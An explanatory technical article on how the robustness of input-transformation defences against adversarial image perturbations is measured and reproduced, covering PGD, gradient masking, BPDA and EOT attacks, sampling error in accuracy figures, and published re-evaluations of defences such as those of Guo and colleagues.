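# Reproducibility of Input-Transformation Defences Against Adversarial Examples

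## Input-transformation defences and how their robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a label such as "king penguin" to an image. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier returns a wrong label. The alteration, or perturbation, is typically too faint for a person to notice. An input-transformation defence tries to remove the perturbation while preserving what the image shows, for example by compressing, smoothing, randomly distorting or redrawing the image before the classifier receives it.

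Input-transformation defences are appealing partly because they can often leave the classifier unchanged. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) tried JPEG compression in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, and Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) made this family of defences well known with *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*. Many more followed, often with high reported robustness. Whether other people get similar results when they repeat the work depends a good deal on how the original test measured robustness, so the test needs as much explanation as the defence.

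### The attacker's problem

Every robustness figure depends on a limit on how much the attacker can change an image. Without one, the attacker could replace a photograph of a penguin with one of a dog. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual limit as $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$, where $x$ is the clean image, $x'$ the altered one, $D$ a measure of distance and $\epsilon$ the perturbation budget. The distance is normally one of three norms, which *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) describes. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an attacker may change every pixel, but no value by more than $\epsilon$. The $L_2$ norm is Euclidean distance, which can stay small when many pixels each change a little. The $L_0$ norm counts the altered pixels, regardless of how much each one changed. A common budget for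 small photographs is 8/255 in $L_\infty$, which means that no colour value may change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Within the budget, the attacker wants the perturbation $\delta$ that makes the classifier as wrong as possible. Training a classifier $f$ already requires a loss function $L$, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the correct label $y$. The attacker borrows it and pushes the other way:

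$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

This is an untargeted attack, since any wrong label will do. A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong label.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network, so attackers climb towards a solution. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases, and backpropagation computes all of these rates in one backward pass through the network. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as a near-universal test among attacks that rely on gradients, takes many smaller ones:

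$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^k + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x^k), y)\right)\right)$$

In practice, under an $L_\infty$ budget, the loop runs like this:

1. Pick a random starting point within $\epsilon$ of the clean image.
2. Run the classifier on it and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel value up or down by the step size $\alpha$, whichever direction raises the loss.
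4. Where a value has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its clean original, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$. Also keep every value within the range that a valid image allows.
5. Return to step 2, for anything from tens to thousands of rounds, and perhaps start over from other random points.

Two numbers come out of a test. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the defended model classifies correctly. It matters because a heavy transformation can wipe out the penguin along with the perturbation. Robust accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget:

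$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[c(x_i + \delta_i) = y_i\right]$$

where $c$ is the predicted class and $\delta_i$ is the perturbation that the attack found for image $i$.

The $\delta_i$ that an attack finds need not be the worst perturbation within the budget. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, since a better attack might find perturbations that the earlier one missed. Clean accuracy is an average-case measure, and Carlini and colleagues point out that a few hundred or thousand random samples give a decent estimate of average-case performance, while no amount of sampling does the same for the worst case.

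Papers also differ in which images they count when measuring accuracy. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested on 5,000 images that all of their undefended networks classified correctly, so the undefended clean accuracy is 100% by construction. Guo and colleagues also counted images that the network misclassified without an attack, so robust accuracies from the two papers are not directly comparable.

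### Three families of transformation

With a transformation $t$ applied to the input, the defended classifier is $f(t(x))$. Under attack, the input becomes $x+\delta$ and the output is $f(t(x+\delta))$. Designers mostly want $t(x) \approx x$ so that $f$ can still recognise what is in the image.

Some transformations are fixed: the same image always gives the same output. Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to a coarser scale. Guo and colleagues went from 8 bits to 3, which leaves 8 possible values per channel where there had been 256. If those 8 levels are evenly spaced they lie about 36 units apart, so a shift of 8 units usually vanishes in the rounding, though a value that sat close to a boundary will jump a whole level. (Xu and colleagues used the same operation mainly as a detector: if the model's predictions before and after rounding differ by a lot, the input is suspect.)

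JPEG compression also rounds, but it rounds frequency coefficients. According to *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021), the encoder converts the image from red, green and blue into a brightness channel and two colour channels, cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8 pixels, and uses a discrete cosine transform to express each block as 64 frequency coefficients. It then quantises, or rounds, the coefficients using a table that preserves low frequencies and discards fine detail, to which human eyes are less sensitive. Decompression runs the steps in reverse. Defenders hope that much of the perturbation is in the fine detail.

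Total variation minimisation looks for the smoothest image that still agrees with the input. Guo and colleagues keep a random selection of pixels, marked by a mask $M$, and solve

$$\min_{z} \; \|M \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda \, \mathrm{TV}(z)$$

where $\mathrm{TV}(z)$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and $\lambda$ sets how much smoothness counts. The minimisation is deterministic, but the choice of pixels is not, so their version is really a hybrid of a fixed and a random defence. The same paper includes image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from small patches cut out of clean photographs, so that no pixel in the result comes from the attacker.

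The second family applies a fresh random change to every input. The cropping defence of Guo and colleagues takes 30 random crops of 90×90 pixels from a 224×224 image, enlarges each to full size and averages the 30 predictions. Xie and colleagues resize the image to a random side length between 299 and 330 pixels and place it at a random position on a 331×331 black canvas, which gives 12,528 possible arrangements.

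Chains of random distortions take this much further. The best-known is the Barrage of Random Transforms, or BaRT, from 2019. For each image, according to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), it draws a random set of transformations, a random order for them and random parameters for each, from groups that include JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming, colour changes and denoising. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, write such a chain as

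$$t(x;\theta) = t_{\theta^{(S)}} \circ \cdots \circ t_{\theta^{(1)}}(x)$$

where each $\theta^{(s)}$ holds a type of transformation, a coin toss for whether to apply it, and a strength. Their version of the defence averages the classifier's probabilities over $n$ such draws and picks the largest. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the reasoning behind the size of the barrage: the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the chain, and an attacker can hardly prepare for all of them. An ordered choice of 5 transformations out of 30 already allows about 17 million chains, before anyone draws a strength.

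Purification, the remaining family, uses a generative or compression model to rebuild the whole image. An autoencoder compresses the image into a short code and reconstructs it from that code. Other methods search a generative model's possible outputs for an image close to the input. Diffusion purification adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step. The rebuilt image should resemble the model's training data, which contained no perturbations.

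### Why rounding and sampling spoil gradients

PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the original pixels, and the transformation now stands in between. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y) = J_t(x)^{\top} \, \nabla_z L(f(z), y)\Big|_{z = t(x)}$$

where $J_t(x)$ holds the derivative of every output pixel of $t$ with respect to every input pixel.

Suppose $t$ is a rounding function. It is piecewise constant, so its derivative is zero except at the jumps, where it does not exist. $J_t$ is therefore zero almost everywhere, and so is the whole product. Because the sign of zero is zero, the PGD update adds nothing and the attack returns its starting point. The evaluator then records a robust accuracy close to the clean accuracy, even if a damaging perturbation lies well inside the budget.

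If $t$ is random, the gradient may be correct only for the draw used to compute it. The attacker tunes the perturbation to a particular crop or padding, but the defence draws a different one at test time. The gradient can also vanish or explode when purification runs a network many times to rebuild the input, because computing it multiplies many derivatives together.

All of these are cases of gradient masking, in which the model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term obfuscated gradients for masking that a defence's design necessarily causes. The paper also lists symptoms of masking. A one-step attack may beat an iterative one, a black-box attack may beat one with full access to the model, or an attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation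 may sometimes fail. Any of these results probably means that the attack is flawed.

### BPDA and EOT

Athalye and colleagues' remedy for a transformation without usable derivatives is the backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real $t$ going forward and swaps in a differentiable stand-in $\tilde{t}$ only when computing gradients:

$$\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y) \approx J_{\tilde{t}}(x)^{\top} \, \nabla_z L(f(z), y)\Big|_{z = t(x)}$$

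The simplest stand-in is the identity. Since $t(x) \approx x$ by design, the attacker can treat $J_t$ as the identity matrix, compute the classifier's gradient at the transformed image and apply it directly to the original pixels. Machine learning researchers had long used this trick, called the straight-through estimator, to train networks that contain rounding. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) still uses it to pass gradients through JPEG compression, so that protective perturbations on personal photographs survive being saved as a JPEG.

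If the identity function approximates the transformation too crudely, the attacker can train a small network to imitate the transformation and use that network's derivatives instead. Both approximations make each step slightly inaccurate, so BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack. A poor approximation also gives poor gradients, which weaken the attack and can make the defence look more robust than it is.

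For random transformations the remedy is expectation over transformation, EOT. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, devised it for physical objects that had to fool a classifier from any camera angle, and the same mathematics works against a defence that randomises its input. The attacker maximises the average loss over the distribution $T$ of transformations. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a sample will do:

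$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[L(f(t(x)), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)), y), \qquad t_i \sim T$$

with $n$ fresh draws at every step of PGD. Against a defence that both rounds and randomises, an attacker can use BPDA inside each term of the sum.

EOT bears directly on the argument that BaRT is robust because it has so many possible transformation chains. The attacker only needs a perturbation that works on a typical chain, and does not have to enumerate all 17 million. Carlini and colleagues warn that a moderate number of random draws is often enough to find one, but the number needed for a given defence has to be determined empirically. With too few draws, the averaged gradient is mostly noise.

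Randomness also complicates scoring. Sitawarin and colleagues generate each adversarial image once, classify it under ten random seeds and report the mean accuracy. A stricter rule would count an image as misclassified if any single draw misclassifies it, which gives a lower score. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that many researchers use as a standard test, was designed for deterministic models. It usually stops attacking an image after the first misclassification, which may be due to chance if the defence is random.

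### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the network, its weights and the defence. If the defence is random, the attacker knows the distribution of transformations but not the draws that the defence will make at test time. Carlini and colleagues compare those draws to a cryptographic key, a small secret that the defender can replace at will while the algorithm stays public. A gray-box attacker, as Guo and colleagues use the term, has the network and its weights but does not know about the input transformation. A black-box attacker either sees only outputs, which may be full probabilities or just the top label, or builds perturbations on a substitute network and hopes that they transfer. In Guo and colleagues' black-box test, the attacker used a substitute network trained on ordinary images, while the defender classified with a network trained on transformed images.

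Whether an attack is static or adaptive is separate from how much the attacker knows. A static attack ignores the defence, while an adaptive attack targets the defence under test, for instance by choosing a BPDA substitute for its rounding step or by averaging over its randomness. Gray-box attacks are static by definition, but a white-box attack is also static if the evaluator only runs PGD on the undefended network.

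Attackers can also adapt to a defence to different degrees, as the tests by Xie and colleagues illustrate. Their "vanilla" attacker ignored the random layers, a second optimised against one preset pattern of resizing and padding, and a third used an ensemble of preset patterns. They ruled out attacking all 12,528 patterns at once as computationally impossible. An EOT attacker would sample new patterns at every step, which requires less computation than attacking them all and does not tie the perturbation to a few preset patterns.

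Carlini and colleagues hold that evaluators learn much only from adaptive attacks. They consider surviving a static attack necessary but far from sufficient, and see no justification for studying an attacker who does not know that the defence exists. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defence that relies on attackers' ignorance loses its robustness once someone publishes the code, although a defender could fairly argue, for a particular deployment, that real attackers often lack such knowledge.

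## What it means to reproduce a robustness result

Researchers can check a published robust accuracy in four ways: by running the original code unchanged, reimplementing the defence from the paper, changing its settings, or testing the same defence against stronger attacks. People call all four "reproducing the result", but a defence can pass one check and fail another.

| Test | What stays fixed | What changes | What a failure would show |
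| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rerun | Code, settings, images, attack | The people, the computer, perhaps the software versions | The published figure does not follow from the published code, or it depends on something nobody recorded |
| Reimplementation | The published description and, ideally, the attack | All the code for the defence | The description omits something important, or one of the two versions has a bug |
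| Parameter variation | The design of the defence and the type of attack | Settings such as compression strength, number of random draws or attack iterations | The result holds only for particular settings |
| Re-evaluation | The defence, its weights and the perturbation budget | The attack | The first attack missed perturbations, so the figure was too high |

A rerun usually takes the least effort of these, if the code still runs. But a successful rerun is weak evidence, because the new team inherits every bug in the old code. Rebuilding the defence can reveal such bugs. The *ICLR 2018 Reproducibility Challenge* asked students and other researchers to check papers submitted to that machine learning conference. Its organisers mentioned this benefit of reimplementation, though they called it "a higher bar" than using the authors' code. They asked participants to work out which parts of a paper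 they could reproduce and what resources that took, rather than give a simple pass or fail.

Carlini and colleagues report that the team that re-examined the defences from the same conference spent five times longer rebuilding them than attacking them. If a rebuilt defence scores lower than the original, the result is also hard to interpret, because the original figure may have been wrong or the rebuild may be a weaker defence. *Beware the Black-Box* rebuilt BaRT without its source code, following advice from BaRT's authors as closely as possible, but a software incompatibility meant that one of the denoising steps had to run with less random settings.

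### How the four tests fit the standard terms

The Association for Computing Machinery, which awards badges to papers whose results others have checked, distinguishes three cases in *Artifact Review and Badging*. A result is repeatable if researchers can reliably obtain it again themselves. It is reproducible if an independent group can obtain it by rerunning the experiment with the authors' code and data, and replicable if an independent group can obtain it by reimplementing the experiment with code and data developed completely independently.

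Older papers need some care because ACM has swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability", as *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. Other fields define the terms differently. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reserves "replicability" for studies that collect their own data. Rebuilding a defence and testing it on the same public images combines new code with old data, which fits neither of the Academies' definitions neatly. Parameter variation comes closest to what the Academies call generalisability, meaning whether a finding holds in other contexts.

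Re-evaluation differs from the other kinds of check because the re-evaluator is trying to get a lower robustness figure. ACM's definition of replication allows a different measuring system, but the new system should still return the same measurement. Even if the re-evaluator succeeds, the original figure may still be replicable, in that anyone who runs the original attack will get it again.

### Why a reproduced figure is still an upper bound

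Write $R(a)$ for the robust accuracy that an evaluator measures with attack $a$. The accuracy under the worst perturbation in the budget is

$$R^{*} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathbb{1}\left[c(x_i + \delta) = y_i\right]$$

For a deterministic model and any attack $a$ that stays within the budget, $R^{*} \le R(a)$. Two laboratories that run the same attack on the same model should agree on $R(a)$, but their agreement is no evidence about the gap between $R(a)$ and $R^{*}$. For example, an "attack" that returns every image unchanged gives a robust accuracy equal to the clean accuracy, and every laboratory will reproduce that figure exactly.

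Guo and colleagues claimed that their best defence eliminated 60% of strong gray-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box attacks. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the gray-box results with a different network, InceptionV3 instead of ResNet-50, and then circumvented total variation minimisation and image quilting with BPDA and EOT. The original measurement was sound for attackers who ignored the transformation. But Carlini and colleagues argue that if a defence claimed 99% and later work reduced it to 80%, everyone should cite 80%, because "the original result is wrong".

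The problem recurs with each new version of a defence. According to *Keep It Real* (2025), Lee and Kim defeated a diffusion purification method by Nie and colleagues, proposed an improved one, and tested it only with the attack that had defeated the original. Repeating that test would show only how the new defence performs against an attack designed for the old one.

A proof would supply a lower bound on robust accuracy. This bound, called certified accuracy, is the share of images for which someone has proved that no perturbation within the budget changes a correct label. Li, Xie and Li's survey of such methods, *SoK* (2020), reports it alongside accuracy under PGD, which is an upper bound, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two. But existing proof techniques often require a network designed for them, as Carlini and colleagues note, and most input-transformation defences come without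 a certificate.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, estimated some of the gap without a proof. They took a slice of one to six dimensions through the space around an image, searched it with a grid of points or random sampling, and checked whether PGD, confined to the same slice, also found the adversarial examples there. On an undefended network, a single run of PGD found 92% of the images that any method had shown to be vulnerable, and 10 restarts found all of them. On a network defended by k-Winners-Take-All, which alters the network's internals rather than its input, a single run found 63% and 20 restarts found only 91%. The method needs a deterministic model, and because it searches only a few of several thousand dimensions, it can show that an attack misses something but not how much it misses overall.

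### Errors in the attack and errors in the defence

Anyone can verify that an attack succeeded by measuring the altered image's distance from the clean one and running it through the classifier. No similar check can show whether an attack failed because no adversarial example exists or because, say, the step size was wrong. Bugs in attack code therefore mostly reduce the number of successful attacks and make the defence look stronger. A bug that lets perturbations exceed the budget makes the defence look weaker, but measuring the distance will catch it. Carlini and colleagues write that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in how someone applied them.

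The largest rebuilding effort in this area, DeepSec's *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, implemented 16 attacks and 13 defences under one interface, which created many opportunities for error. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, checked four of the attacks and one of the defences and found at least one significant flaw in each. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, DeepSec reported a 30.4% success rate for the fast gradient sign method, while Carlini's own version reached 66% on the same model. For PGD, DeepSec reported 82.4%, compared with 100% in earlier work. DeepSec also reported that an attacker with a budget of 0.6 succeeded less often than one with a budget of 0.2. This is suspicious even without a rerun, because every perturbation allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger.

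Errors in implementing a defence can make its measured robustness too high or too low. Carlini checked one of DeepSec's defences, adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples. DeepSec's version also trained on clean images, used a small network instead of a large one, and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. DeepSec concluded that an older and weaker form of adversarial training worked better, contradicting prior results, and Carlini suspects that these differences are the reason. These mistakes probably made a good defence look bad. A mistake that breaks the gradient, such as an accidental rounding step, would instead make PGD fail and a useless defence look robust. A bug in the evaluation can have the same effect, as happened with a defence called Sabre.

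If a rebuilt defence scores lower than the original, both versions need checking before anyone draws a conclusion. A lower score from a re-evaluation is easier to trust, provided the defence is unchanged and the attack stays within the budget, because others can check the misclassified images. If a re-evaluation doesn't lower the score, it gives only another upper bound on robustness. That bound may be loose for purification defences because attacks on them are hard to run. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) still lists memory limits and "stochastic instability" as obstacles to testing random purifiers properly.

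### How much of a difference is chance

Suppose a paper reports 50% and a new test returns 47%. Whether that is a discrepancy depends first on how many images each team used. For an accuracy of $p$ on $N$ randomly chosen images, the usual 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

At 50% accuracy, this comes to about ±3.1 points on 1,000 images, ±4.3 on 512 and ±1.0 on 10,000. When two teams draw separate samples, the uncertainty in the difference is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or ±4.4 points for two samples of 1,000, so a drop from 50% to 47% would be within the margin of error. Researchers still use small samples. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses 500 images for most of its attack tests (±4.4 points at 50%) and 100 for one measurement that involves 10 purification runs. With 100 images, the interval for a share near 50% would be ±9.8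 points.

People sometimes mistake this kind of noise for a failure to reproduce. In *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis*, Moulton, McCully and Hastings (2024) tried to rerun the toolkit behind the *SoK* survey and got only a subset of its tests to work. For two of the five models they compared, clean accuracy was 78% against a published 83.27%, and 28% against 35.87%. They call some of these differences "quite profound". They don't report how many images the rerun used, but all five of their figures are whole percentages, which suggests it was 100. If so, the intervals around the published figures would be about ±7.3 and ±9.4 points, and both gaps would fall within them. The software was hard to get running, but these two gaps are poor evidence that anything had changed.

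None of these intervals accounts for the error introduced by a weak attack. The National Academies illustrate the difference between precision and accuracy with arrows clustered tightly on a target but far from the bull's eye. Similarly, testing more images makes a robustness estimate more precise but does not remove the bias from a weak attack. The true robustness is unknown, but a weak attack always makes the estimate too high.

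Random defences introduce another source of variance. With a deterministic defence, two people who classify the same altered images should get identical results, so even a gap of one point calls for an explanation. With a random defence each image $i$ has some probability $p_i$ of a correct classification. If the evaluator classifies each of $N$ randomly chosen images under $m$ independent draws and averages, the variance of the score is

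$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{R}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[p_i(1-p_i)\right]}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from the choice of images and the second from the defence's random draws. For $m=1$ they add up to $p(1-p)/N$, so the earlier interval already includes both. The second term remains even when the tests use the same images. If half of 1,000 altered images have a 90% chance of a correct label and the other half have a 10% chance, the score averages 50%, but repeated tests on those images with one draw per image will scatter by about ±1.9 points. Using ten draws per image reduces the scatter to about ±0.6 points.

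The formula assumes that chance acts on each image separately, which is not always true. Carlini ran DeepSec's fast gradient sign attack 16 times and got a mean success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If chance had acted on each image independently, the standard deviation for the 1,000 images DeepSec attacked would have been about 1.5 points. Something must have affected the results for many images at once. Only repeated runs of the whole attack can reveal that kind of variation, and DeepSec published no error bars.

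Two teams also need to use the same rules for scoring and seeding. Lucas and colleagues point out that if a defence classifies image $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$, and an attacker may submit the image $k$ times, the defence is right every time with probability $p_i^k$. An image classified correctly 90% of the time is therefore classified correctly on all ten attempts only 35% of the time. They also tested DiffPure, the purifier by Nie and colleagues, under different noise settings. Its robust accuracy was 67% when every prediction used the same noise, 83% when the defence alternated between two noise patterns, and 88% when the noise was fully random. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising rather than the randomness, though some of the 21-point gap between fixed and fully random noise may reflect an attack that is poorly suited to random defences. A rerun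 that accidentally resets the random seed before each prediction would therefore produce a much lower figure than the published one.

### Comparing the same images

Much of the noise disappears if both tests use the same images and the teams compare them one by one. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the first test counts as correct and $c$ the number that only the second does. The difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/N$, and its standard error is

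$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

Images on which both tests agree do not affect the difference in accuracy. If the earlier fall from 50% to 47% was measured on 1,000 shared images, and 40 went from right to wrong while 10 went from wrong to right, the interval is 3 ± 1.4 points, so the drop is clearly more than chance. With separate samples, the interval would be 3 ± 4.4 points, which includes zero.

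Comparing results image by image only works if the original paper gives the result for each image and both tests cover the same images. DeepSec reported that one attack succeeded 39% of the time against a defence and a related attack 16.3%. The first percentage is of 134 images that had already fooled an undefended model, and the second is of all 1,000 images. The first attack therefore fooled about 52 images and the second about 163, even though the second had the lower reported success rate.

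Results for each image also allow an evaluator to combine attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\left[c(x_i + a(x_i)) = y_i\right]$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks and $a(x_i)$ is the perturbation that attack $a$ finds for image $x_i$. If one attack fools images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another fools images 31 to 70, each leaves 60% accuracy on its own, and so does the average of the two, which is how DeepSec scored its defences. Together they leave 30%. For a random defence, an evaluator should classify each success again under fresh draws before counting it, or the minimum will collect flukes.

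### Which defences get a second test

No published study appears to have rerun, rebuilt and varied a large set of input-transformation defences under one protocol. DeepSec comes closest in scale, but it created its attacks on an undefended model and replayed them against the defences, so even without the bugs it would have measured only how well static attacks transfer. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compares defences under common attacks and reports accuracy over a range of budgets. Its defences include JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction, Xie and colleagues' random resizing and padding, and RandMix. Its white-box tests use 20 iterations, whereas Carlini and colleagues expect such attacks to need up to 100 or 1,000 to converge.

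The rest of the evidence comes from case studies and re-evaluations, in which researchers choose their targets. They will probably pick defences that look breakable, because a failed attack might only mean that the attack was poor, which leaves little to publish. The share of broken defences is therefore likely to be higher among those re-tested than among all those published, though nobody knows by how much. Re-evaluators also prefer prominent defences with available code, which may well be better than average, and this would make the difference smaller.

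Some studies are less exposed to this problem. Athalye and colleagues drew their targets from a single conference, ICLR 2018, which leaves less room for picking easy ones. *FlowPure* (2025) proposes a new purification defence and tests it next to existing ones with fully adaptive white-box attacks. Robust accuracy dropped sharply for every defence in the comparison, including the new one, which is a result its authors had every reason not to want. (They add that white-box tests may deserve less weight as the main benchmark, since real attackers often have less access.)

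Most defences never get a second test. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues counted about one re-evaluation paper for every ten that proposed defences. For a defence that nobody has re-tested, the best available figure is the upper bound its own authors measured.

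## Repeating the original tests with attacks built for the defence

A few defences were retested. The most telling retest was of the image transformations of Guo and colleagues, because the same researchers confirmed the published accuracy and then reduced it to zero. Whether that refutes the original work depends on what Guo and colleagues claimed, which was not entirely consistent.

### The claims for image transformations

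Guo and colleagues worked with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and a ResNet-50 network that classifies about 76% of clean test images correctly. They used four attacks: the fast gradient sign method, an iterative version of it with 10 steps, DeepFool, and an attack by Carlini and Wagner. DeepFool treats the boundary between classes as flat, steps towards it and repeats, in this case five times. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a small $L_2$ perturbation that changes the label. To put all four on one scale, they measured the normalised dissimilarity

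$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\|x_n - x'_n\|_2}{\|x_n\|_2}$$

so a value of 0.06 means that the perturbation, treated as a vector, is on average 6% as long as the image.

When the transformation was added only at test time, averaging over random crops gave 40–60% accuracy under attack, and total variation minimisation and quilting gave 30–40%. Retraining the network on transformed images helped a lot. In the black-box test, where the perturbations came from an ordinary network, quilting withstood 80–90% of attacks even at a dissimilarity near 0.08. The best combination applied cropping, total variation minimisation and quilting before a different network, Inception-v4, and had about 71% accuracy under attack, compared with 75% on clean images.

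In a harder test, the attacker had access to the retrained networks and their weights, but still not to the transformation. At a dissimilarity of 0.06, accuracy was 41–50% with cropping, 31–48% with total variation minimisation and 31–40% with quilting, depending on the attack. Accuracy on clean images was 65–70%. For comparison, Guo and colleagues ran the attacks on a network that Tramèr and others had trained on adversarial examples from several models. Its accuracy was 69% against the fast gradient sign method, 5% against the iterative version and 2% against DeepFool. Guo and colleagues conceded that the comparison favoured their defences in one respect, because their attacker lacked access to part of the defence.

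They attributed the strength of their two best defences to non-differentiability and randomness, but randomness doesn't explain all of their results. Quilting is random only if it chooses among several similar patches. In the test-time experiment and the 80–90% black-box experiment, they always took the single nearest patch, so a random choice of patches can't have protected those images.

Guo and colleagues describe their harder test inconsistently. They label it gray-box and say that the attacker has no access to the transformation, but they conclude that cropping, total variation minimisation and quilting are "fairly robust defenses in the white-box setting". None of their five experiments includes an attack that takes the transformation into account. Such an attack refutes their claim if it was white-box, but not if it was gray-box, because a gray-box claim doesn't cover attacks on the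 transformation itself. Athalye and colleagues read the claim as white-box. They chose their targets from papers that argued for white-box robustness, and wrote that Guo and colleagues had not succeeded in white-box attacks, although Guo and colleagues hadn't tried any.

### Five defences against BPDA and EOT

On ImageNet, Athalye and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly selected images, trying to make the classifier assign each one a randomly chosen wrong class. This is harder than the untargeted attack that Guo and colleagues used, so a success is stronger evidence against a defence. On the smaller datasets, Athalye and colleagues ran untargeted attacks over the whole test set. Of the defences they attacked, the table lists those that use input transformations. An $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031 is about 8/255.

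| Defence | Data and budget | Accuracy claimed under attack | Original figure confirmed? | Technique | Accuracy afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformations of Guo and colleagues | ImageNet, normalised $L_2$ 0.01 | Over 60% for the strongest | Yes, on another network | EOT, BPDA or both | 0% for the strongest |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 0.031 | 32.8% | Not stated | EOT | 0% |
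| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 0.031 | 50% | Not stated | BPDA | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 0.031 | 80% | Yes | BPDA | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 0.031 | 46% | Not stated | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, $L_2$ 0.005 | About 70% to over 95%, depending on the model, with no limit on the perturbation | Not stated | BPDA | 55% |

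EOT was enough to defeat cropping, because cropping is random but differentiable. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression are deterministic but not differentiable, and BPDA defeated them by treating each as the identity function when computing gradients. Defeating total variation minimisation and quilting took both techniques. Combining several of these defences would probably not have helped much, because ensembles are usually only slightly stronger than their strongest member.

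(The "over 60%" in the table is accuracy at a dissimilarity of 0.01. It is a different quantity from the 60% in Guo and colleagues' abstract, which is the share of gray-box attacks that their best defence eliminated, at much larger perturbations.)

Athalye and colleagues give two different budgets for the attack. Their summary table lists a root-mean-square perturbation of 0.005, but their text gives 0.05 and equates it with a normalised dissimilarity of 0.01. Only the smaller figure can be right. A normalised dissimilarity of 0.01 means that the perturbation's root-mean-square value is 1% of the image's. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the image's value is at most 1 and the perturbation's is at most 0.01. Repeating the attack at 0.05 would give the attacker about ten times the intended budget.

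The 32.8% for random resizing and padding comes from Xie and colleagues' ensemble attack. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack overfitted to its preset patterns. With new patterns at every step, they reached the chosen wrong class for all images. This held even when they required the defence to misclassify an image ten times out of ten, which made success by chance very unlikely.

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value $x$ with $l$ binary digits:

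$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With ten levels, thermometer encoding turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. The digits jump between 0 and 1, so ordinary gradients are useless. The defence was therefore published with an attack for discrete inputs, logit-space projected gradient ascent, which was also used to make adversarial examples for training. In the original results, perturbations transferred from another network cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80% despite having far more information, a warning sign that the attack was weak.

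For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp,

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1)$$

and kept the real encoding for the forward pass. Accuracy without adversarial training fell to 1% at half the claimed budget. With adversarial training it fell to 30%, which is lower than the 47% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept without any encoding. The encoding had apparently made matters worse, because the network had trained against an attack too weak to show it really damaging examples.

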